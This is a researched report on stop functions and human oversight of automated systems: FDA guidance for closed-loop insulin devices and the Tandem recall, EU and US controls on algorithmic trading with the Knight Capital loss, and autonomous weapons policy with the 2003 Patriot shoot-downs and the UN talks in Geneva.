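FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives more detailed, non-binding advice on any device that measures something in the body and adjusts treatment in response, including ventilators and anaesthesia machines. For many details it recommends IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for such controllers, including its clauses on fallback modes, alarms, records and ease of use.

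A device in fallback mode should not obstruct a user who wants to take over. The designer should allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the settings. The FDA recommends that a device show why it left automated mode, how much drug it has delivered and how to resolve the problem. Without the delivery history, a wearer who sees high glucose might inject a full correction on top of insulin that has not yet acted.

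The same problem occurs when control returns to the device. A wearer who loses the sensor signal may inject 3 units with a syringe, which the system cannot detect. The FDA therefore recommends that the device ask users what treatment they have taken in the meantime before automated mode resumes. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with a device that resumes by itself when the signal returns. Such a device has a record of its own doses, but it depends on the wearer to enter the syringe dose without a prompt.

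The FDA also suggests limits on what an algorithm may deliver: a maximum and minimum rate, a limit on how fast the rate may change, and a limit on the total, including drug the body has not yet responded to. A limit on the total would have prevented the 8.4-unit overdose in the earlier example, even if the rest of the algorithm was faulty.

Good automatic control can hide that a patient is getting worse. Suppose an infection doubles a patient's need for insulin. The algorithm raises the dose and glucose stays normal, so no glucose alarm sounds until the pump reaches its maximum rate. By then the infection may be severe. Someone adjusting the dose by hand would have noticed the rising need. The FDA's remedy is to display the amounts delivered, with alarms where necessary, and to warn the user when delivery has stayed at its maximum longer than expected.

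If a device's instructions tell users to recognise a developing danger and intervene, the FDA wants test results from the maker showing that this is an adequate safeguard. It warns that some errors in using automation are hard to foresee in simulation, so makers may have to test the device in actual use. For insulin systems, such tests would have to include nights, when the wearer may sleep through an alarm.

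### The Tandem recall of 2024

A phone app that did not calculate doses caused the best-documented recent failure of an automated insulin system. The t:connect app lets users of Tandem's t:slim X2 pump view pump data and control some functions from an iPhone. Version 2.7, which Tandem released on 12 February 2024, could crash repeatedly, and the phone's operating system restarted it each time. According to FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, the resulting Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery, so the pump could shut down earlier than its user expected and stop delivering insulin.

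By 15 April Tandem had received reports of 224 injuries and no deaths. The recall covered 85,863 devices in the United States, or about 380 for every reported injury. The FDA classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category.

The app and the pump shared no sensor or software, but every Bluetooth message used the pump's battery, a dependence similar to the shared power supplies in nuclear plants. Draining the battery also disabled the fallback, because a pump without power cannot deliver even a preset basal rate. If glucose rose by 40 mg/dL an hour, the wearer in the earlier example would wake after seven hours with a level 280 mg/dL higher than at bedtime.

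Like many vehicle recalls, this was a correction by software and not a removal. It took several attempts:

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Tandem releases version 2.7 |
| 18 March | Tandem starts the recall |
| 26 March | Tandem writes to customers, asking them to install version 2.7.1 or later |
| 9 August | Tandem warns that batteries may still run down with version 2.7.1 |
| 20 August | Tandem releases version 2.8.2 |
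| 9 October | Tandem tells customers to uninstall version 2.8.2 and install it again |

Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) acknowledged in August that some customers' pumps had kept shutting down early after the first fix. The October instruction in FDA's recall record came almost eight months after the faulty release. In the meantime, safety depended on the wearers. Tandem asked them to charge the pump before going to sleep, start charging at the first low-battery alert, and always carry other means of taking insulin, the only one of these precautions that still helps after the pump has stopped.

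### Approving software changes in advance

The FDA's recall record lists the cause of the Tandem fault as "Software Design Change". Updates are the normal way to correct a device, and the controller rule requires a mechanism for installing them, but each update can introduce a new fault. Manufacturers therefore normally need a new FDA review before making certain changes to a product on the market, as RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* explains.

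In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve some device changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a device with such a plan that is cleared by comparison with an earlier device (its predicate) must remain substantially equivalent to the predicate. It must also be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company cannot get an inadequate product cleared by promising to improve it later.

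FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance for devices that use AI, recommends three parts:

- A description of the planned changes. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), on a related draft for all devices, adds that manufacturers should give a reason for each change.
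- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the company will reduce the risks.

Take an invented company whose controller uses a machine-learning model to predict low glucose half an hour ahead. The company plans to retrain the model once a year on data from more users. Its description covers only the retraining, and leaves the dose limits, the glucose target and the preset basal rate as they are. Its protocol requires a test on 1,000 recorded episodes of low glucose that the model has not seen, and the new model may not miss a larger share than the old one in any age group. Its impact assessment names worse predictions for children as the main risk, because few of the users are children. The first retrained model gives these results:

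| Age group | Episodes | Missed by the old model | Missed by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 800 | 80 (10%) | 48 (6%) |
| Adolescents | 150 | 15 (10%) | 12 (8%) |
| Children | 50 | 5 (10%) | 9 (18%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 69 (6.9%) |

The new model is better overall but fails the test for children, so the company cannot release it under the plan. The company also cannot relax the pass mark after seeing the result, even though the difference is only four episodes and could be chance, because the plan is part of the device's authorisation. It can collect more data from children, retrain the model and test again.

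Raising the maximum dose, offering the system to pregnant women, or removing its need for meal information would fall outside this plan and would probably need a new submission. A company can't avoid new submissions by putting every change it might want into the plan. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes the FDA's draft guidance for all devices, under which a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications" that the manufacturer can verify and validate. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the final AI guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still requires a new submission.

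Such plans speed up improvements that a manufacturer can foresee, but they are poorly suited to emergency repairs, and recall procedures have to deal with unforeseen problems. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists fixes for safety problems and recalls among the changes that are generally unsuitable, along with new patient populations and changes that may need new clinical data. Tandem could hardly have described in February a repair for a fault it had not yet discovered.

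The U.S. Code also limits how far devices can drift through a series of small changes. Only the version that the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan, may serve as a predicate. Otherwise a competitor could compare its product with an updated version that the agency had never examined, then update its own product, and the next competitor could do the same.

Within the plan, however, the company runs the tests itself, so their quality matters. Recorded data can show whether a new model would have predicted low glucose, but not what would have happened if it had set the doses, because the recorded glucose levels partly reflect the old model's decisions. Testing the whole loop requires either patients or a simulated body that responds to each dose. In its closed-loop guidance, the FDA accepts simulation as a supplement or alternative to clinical studies if the manufacturer can show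 that the simulated body is realistic enough for the purpose. The FDA also says that the simulation used for testing will generally differ from the one used to design the algorithm. If both used the same simulated body, an error in it could affect both the design and the test, making a flawed algorithm appear to work.

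## Trading algorithms and the duty to be able to cancel every order

A faulty trading algorithm can ruin the firm that runs it and distort prices for other investors, and stopping it does not undo the trades it has already made. Few laws specify a stop function for software as exactly as the EU's rules on algorithmic trading.

An order is an offer to buy or sell, which a firm can withdraw until someone accepts it and it becomes a trade. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), defines trading as algorithmic if a computer determines an order's timing, price, quantity or similar details, even if a trader must approve each order. The rules therefore cover what Baum and Laux call gates as well as switches.

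### What a firm must be able to cancel

The detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU. Under Article 12, an investment firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. This "kill functionality", as the Regulation calls it, covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* lists the article as applicable since 3 January 2018.

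The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Otherwise it could not cancel one faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling all the others.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm may combine switches and procedures instead of having a single button for all its systems, provided that one decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. ESMA also suggests gradual procedures, because a sudden withdrawal could disturb the market.

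Compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules, must at all times have direct access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. This gives people other than the traders who profit from an algorithm the power to stop it.

Article 12 applies only to orders that are waiting for a buyer or seller. If the algorithm keeps running, it can send new orders a moment after the firm has cancelled the old ones. Other articles fill this gap by requiring firms to be able to switch an algorithm off where necessary in stressed markets, and to shut it down without creating disorderly trading.

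### Limits, alerts and independent monitoring

Most of the protection comes from automatic checks that the firm applies before an order leaves its systems.

| Control | An error it could stop |
|---|---|
| Price limits | An offer of €100 for a share that trades at €10 |
| Maximum order value and volume | An order for 1,000,000 shares instead of 1,000 |
| Maximum number of messages | Thousands of orders and cancellations a second |
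| Limit on repeated executions | A strategy that makes the same purchase again and again |

When a strategy reaches the limit on repeated executions, the trading system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. The Regulation does not require anyone outside the firm to approve the restart.

The firm must also monitor its algorithms in real time while it is sending orders, and its systems must generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. The law sets no fixed deadline for the human response, which must come "as soon as possible". An algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second could send 5,000 before the alert appears, so the automatic limits matter more.

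The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor the algorithmic trading. The independent monitors must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. Nuclear plants separate protection equipment from control equipment, and this rule applies the same principle to people. ESMA adds that the head of a trading desk is not independent of its traders, and that an IT department lacks the power to challenge them.

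Before a firm deploys an algorithm, it must test it away from the live market, check that it works with the venue's systems, and set limits on its orders, positions and number of venues. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the deployment. Every year, the firm must assess its compliance and test whether its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months. It must also test its continuity plans annually, including its policy on using the kill function and its arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions.

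### The US market access rule

US law emphasizes rejecting bad orders more than cancelling them. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access to one.

Under the US rule *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, fall outside reasonable limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep its financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so customers cannot switch them off. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

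The 2011 text does not mention a kill function. A broker without one might still break the general duty to manage the risks of market access, but the rule lets the broker decide how to manage them.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through a software error. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

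The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that divides customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

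In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once activated it. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, orders for the new programme activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders to the exchanges because the counter no longer stopped it.

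Senior employees saw a large position building up in one account as the market opened. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the account to any control that would block further orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each one came from.

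Knight's technicians tried to find and correct the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

In 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Other investors traded at distorted prices as a result. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

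Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both what it had bought and what it had sold. If the positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second. The table shows how much an earlier stop would have saved if losses were proportional to positions.

| Orders stop after | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
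| 5 seconds | $12 million | $0.9 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

At this rate, the position would have passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. An automatic block could have stopped it there. An EU-style alert after five seconds, followed by 55 seconds of human thought, would still have cost about $10 million. (A smaller position moves prices less, so the real losses from an early stop would probably have been lower.)

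### Which requirement would have caught each fault

The EU Regulation came later and would not have applied to Knight's US trading, but it addresses many of the same faults.

| What went wrong | US rule, already in force | EU Regulation, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| One server missed the new code | General duty to manage risk | Review of material changes, records of who made and approved them |
| Nobody retested Power Peg in 2005 | General duty to manage risk | Testing before substantial updates |
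| Staff ignored 97 emails | General duty to manage risk | Real-time alerts about unexpected trading |
| Orders continued after the customers' orders were filled | Rejection of duplicate orders | Limit on repeated executions |
| Positions exceeded the limit | Rejection of orders beyond capital limits | Automatic block on orders that threaten risk limits |
| Technicians changed the router while it was trading | Supervisory procedures | Shutdown plan, kill functionality, review of changes |

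The limit on repeated executions looks like the best match because, like the capital limit, it works even if nobody understands the fault. A maximum order size would have helped much less, since each of Knight's orders could be small.

Some of the other requirements might not have helped Knight. Article 11 of the EU Regulation requires a review before a change, but a reviewer could have approved the plan before the technician missed a server. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. The emails reported a software error rather than unusual trading, so a firm might not have connected them to its trading alerts. Kill functionality would have cancelled any waiting orders, but Knight's main problem was that millions of orders had already become trades and the router kept sending more, so Knight needed to disconnect the router.

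The Knight case also shows that a self-assessment can reveal little. Knight's staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied Rule 15c3-5. But the staff had mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In his certificate, the chief executive stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying, because of a drafting error he did not notice.

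Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks quoted prices based on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss was probably the stronger warning to other firms.

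### What remains after a stop

When Knight's router stopped, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it would have to buy back. Cancelling orders could not undo these trades.

Knight's long and short positions nearly balanced, differing by $350 million, so a 1% fall in every share price would have cost it only about $3.5 million. Most of the loss therefore probably came from price moves in the individual shares it traded. Its buying had pushed some prices up and its selling had pushed others down, and it had to reverse those trades at worse prices.

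Even a correct cancellation can increase a firm's risk. Suppose an algorithm buys €50 million of shares and places an order to sell €50 million of futures to protect the firm if the market falls. If someone uses the kill function before the futures order executes, the firm keeps the shares without the protection, and a 2% fall would cost it €1 million. To reach a safe state, a trading firm therefore also needs a plan for its positions and someone to carry it out after the algorithms have stopped.

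When many firms cancel their orders at once, the market can be left with few buyers. Suppose investors have placed orders to buy 50,000 shares at €100, 50,000 at €99 and 50,000 at €90. A pension fund could sell 40,000 shares at €100. But if algorithmic traders placed nine-tenths of the orders at the top two prices and cancel them all, the fund could sell only 5,000 shares at €100 and 5,000 at €99, and would get €90 each for the other 30,000. The price would have fallen by 10% without any news about the company, and this fall may trigger other firms' limits.

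In the US flash crash of 6 May 2010, many automated systems paused after sharp price movements, as designed, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. Trading in a major stock index future stopped for five seconds, after which its price steadied and recovered.

Exchanges can halt trading for everyone, which avoids leaving some traders in a market with too few others to trade with. In the US, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Exchanges also pause trading in individual shares whose prices move too far. These halts respond to prices, so they can miss a faulty algorithm that spreads its trades over many shares, as Knight's did.

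A trading venue can also stop a single firm from outside. The companion regulation on venues, which appears in Britain's rulebook as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires a venue to have its own kill functionality. The venue can use it at the request of a member that is technically unable to delete its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*, the FCA has proposed moving the venue rules into its own Handbook and adding guidance on outages.

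### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and self-assessments had improved since a review in 2018. But some self-assessments left out parts of the Regulation. Some firms tested their algorithms against too few market conditions, and some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. A few inventories did not record who was allowed to operate each algorithm, which could delay the response in an emergency.

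The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, that it had used attestations with two of the firms to make sure they made progress. The published review does not cover kill functions or machine learning.

ESMA's February 2026 briefing, which it describes as a non-binding tool for national supervisors, covers both (ESMA, 2026). It followed a joint review of pre-trade controls prompted by a flash crash in the Nordic markets on 2 May 2022. That day a Citigroup trader in London, who meant to sell shares worth $58 million, created an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but the trader dismissed a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The algorithm was spreading the order over the day, so the trader had time to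 prevent far greater sales.

ESMA's briefing distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader, from hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones. Traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting a large order. When an algorithm splits an order, the firm should also check that the parts do not add up to more than the original. ESMA says this check is meant to prevent loops, and a loop of this kind caused Knight's loss.

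Machine learning makes it harder to decide when an algorithm has changed enough to need new tests. ESMA advises firms to consider retesting after they retrain a model or alter the logic of a kill switch. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if nightly updates each increased a model's average order size by 1%, that size would double in about 70 trading days. A firm that retested only when a nightly change exceeded 5% would never retest the model. It could avoid this problem by comparing each new version with the last tested version instead of the previous night's.

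ESMA also wants firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits. A firm can cancel an algorithm's orders without understanding why it placed them, but that understanding matters when someone must first decide whether an unusual pattern of trades is a fault or a sensible response to the market.

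ESMA expects firms that buy or rent their algorithms to keep an unconditional power to suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent. The EU AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, so the duty to be able to stop an AI trading system comes from financial law. The Act's list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

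## Autonomous weapons: ending an attack once it has begun

A missile strike cannot be reversed, so the law of war includes a duty to cancel attacks. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. To do this with an autonomous weapon, someone must notice the problem and still be able to send the weapon a command. The United States has not ratified the protocol and sets its own requirements for autonomous weapons in a policy directive.

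### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon can meet this definition even if an operator can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

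The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, puts more weight on what the user knows. Its 2021 position describes a person activating the weapon, whose sensors later trigger a strike when something matches a general target profile. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike.

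| Weapon | US directive | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot picks each target | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Air-defence battery set to fire automatically | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Missile that picks one tank from a column the operator selected | Semi-autonomous | Arguably autonomous |
| Land mine | Outside the directive | Autonomous, in a rudimentary form |

The rules for the missile in the third row depend on how an autonomous weapon is defined. US policy does not require senior officials to review the missile, and relies on procedures that make its sensor likely to see only the selected column. Under the ICRC's approach, the missile could face special limits because the operator doesn't know which vehicle it will hit. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, warns that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed the lack of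 agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means.

A group of government experts that meets at the UN in Geneva adopted a third description in September 2026. It covers weapons and other technology that together can find, choose and attack a target and cause death without a human operator stepping in. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, the components that make up the weapon may change from one attack to the next. This also makes the weapon harder to stop, because if an operator switches off one sensor, another might supply the target data instead. A stop command would therefore have to reach the launcher or every component that could take over.

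### What Directive 3000.09 requires

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Time and area | The weapon completes its attack within the period and area that the commander and operator intend |
| If it cannot | It ends the attack or obtains further input from the operator before continuing |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform does not select new targets by itself |
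| Display | Trained operators can readily understand it and see the system's status |
| Controls | Operators have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions |
| Testing | Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, with new tests after significant changes |

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a radar inside a five-kilometre square before 14:00. If it has found nothing by then, it must either break off or ask for instructions. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it can only break off. The directive leaves designers to decide what the drone does next, and no option is entirely safe. An armed drone that flies home could endanger its own side, and one that lands in a field leaves a live warhead there.

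The rule on lost communications applies to semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon may keep choosing targets after it loses contact, provided it stays within its limits. The directive also does not require every autonomous weapon to have a way for an operator to call it off in flight. Operator-supervised weapons, a separate category, must let operators end an attack before it does unacceptable damage, but the directive does not prohibit weapons outside that category.

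Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must normally review the design of such weapons before development begins. A similar group reviews each weapon again before the armed forces receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these senior reviews, but not the legal assessment, if there is an urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from these senior reviews if they target objects such as missiles.

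Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks, and cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was then known to have gone through senior review. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which examined the text with Human Rights Watch, argued that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop. Both criticisms reflect the directive's limited legal force. It binds the US military, but the department that issued it can change it.

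The department may rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI in national security, and *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it orders the department to update policies. The deadline for updating the autonomous weapons policy was 90 days, which would have ended in early September, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The latest published text still appears to be that of 2023.

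The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In Baum and Laux's terms, the person would change from a gate to a switch. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

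### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot fires interceptors at aircraft and incoming missiles. Its crew can approve each launch, or set the system to fire automatically unless someone intervenes.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because its transponder had lost power. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their screen showed a missile apparently heading towards them, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace because their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They fired, killing both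 men in the Tornado.

The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor. It meant that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the system had fired by itself. The board found that the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad because they reflected missile types from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

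On 2 April Patriot interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command concluded that the aircraft had been mistaken for an Iraqi missile. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the original 2012 directive, gives a more detailed account in his 2018 book *Army of None*. He writes that interference between radars had created a false missile track. Headquarters told the battery to make its launchers ready as a precaution. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and the interceptors found the F/A-18 instead of a missile.

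The crew had to approve the launch in the first case and could turn automatic firing on or off in the second, but neither arrangement prevented the deaths. There was little time to call off the interceptors after launch, because an interceptor travelling at 1.4 kilometres a second reaches an aircraft 20 kilometres away in about 14 seconds.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also noted that Patriot rarely faced a real missile. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The table shows what follows if each sortie gives Patriot one chance to mistake an aircraft for a missile.

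| Sorties misread as missiles | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

Even if a system misread only one sortie in 10,000, almost a third of its alarms would be false. The crew would then shoot down several friendly aircraft if it approved every launch, and might let a real missile through if it hesitated every time.

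Directive 3000.09's limits on time and area would probably not have helped, because both engagements took place when and where Patriot was supposed to be defending. The limit on targets was the faulty one. Patriot's usual role fits the exemption for defending staffed bases, so a similar system could avoid senior review today, but it would still need realistic testing.

### Human judgment or human control

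Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. A commander could therefore satisfy this standard by confirming that a stretch of sea contains only enemy warships before launching a missile that nobody can recall.

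Campaigners and many governments prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Article 36 says this control requires predictable technology, accurate information for the user, and the possibility of timely intervention. The Tornado case shows why supporters of the phrase insist on the word "meaningful". The Patriot crew decided to fire, but their screen showed a false classification and they had no wider picture to check it against.

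Opponents of the phrase "meaningful human control" worry that "control" implies someone steering the weapon throughout, which could rule out useful defences against fast missiles. They also point out that automatic guidance can be more accurate than a person. Supporters reply that the alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", sets no minimum, so each military can decide how little judgement is enough. Neither phrase specifies how many seconds an operator needs. For stopping a weapon, the most important disagreement is whether careful decisions before launch are sufficient or whether someone must be able to intervene afterwards.

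Diplomats have combined the two phrases without settling that disagreement. The 2025 draft from the expert group in Geneva (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". When the group concluded its work in 2026, Turkey joined the consensus but said it understood the references to control and judgement to create no new legal standards and not to require constant direct human control, according to a United Nations transcript.

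### The negotiations in Geneva

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a rule that most states want.

The December 2025 draft states that governments "should" take several measures relevant to supervising and stopping a weapon:

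- Limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can carry out by itself.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning.
- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Give operators understandable displays and controls.

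Because of the words "and/or", a weapon that destroys itself after an hour would satisfy the measure even if nobody could interrupt it during that hour. The draft also does not require anyone to watch the weapon continuously, and it does not define a "timely" deactivation.

During the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon and the assurance that only a human can change its targets and mission. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the report's affirmation that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with international law. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts, and the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed.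 An operator who cannot predict what a weapon will do has little basis for deciding when to stop it, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called adequate predictability and reliability essential for meaningful control.

By then 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, including a majority of the convention's parties. The convention's Seventh Review Conference had to decide in November 2026 whether to begin negotiations. After five days of talks, it gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

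The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. On the new timetable, the experts could still be discussing its legal status in late 2028, and even a binding protocol would apply only to states that accept it.

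### When the link fails

To cancel an attack in flight, an operator needs a communication link, which the enemy has reason to jam. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals that control drones. Engineers have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and with software that completes the final approach after the signal drops. The cable preserves the operator's ability to call off the attack, while the software allows an attack to continue after the operator can no longer stop it.

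Designers have to choose what a weapon does when it loses contact. If it breaks off the attack, the enemy can stop any attack by jamming the link. If it continues, jamming prevents the operator from cancelling the attack to protect people who have entered the area since launch. Unlike driverless cars that can stop at a junction to wait for remote assistance, a missile cannot stop and wait for contact to be restored.

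An enemy might also take over the link and send false commands. In 2011 Iran obtained a US surveillance drone and claimed to have brought it down electronically, although US officials blamed a malfunction. Encryption makes a takeover harder. Designers could also build a link that accepts only an order to abort, so a false command would waste the weapon but could not give it a new target. Neither measure prevents jamming, and any signal the weapon sends back may reveal its position.

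For these reasons, some militaries prefer limits that they set before launch. Such limits are older than computers. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. The 1996 protocol on land mines, part of the convention under which the Geneva talks are held, is stricter about reliability. It requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than 1 in 1,000 to still work after 120 days.

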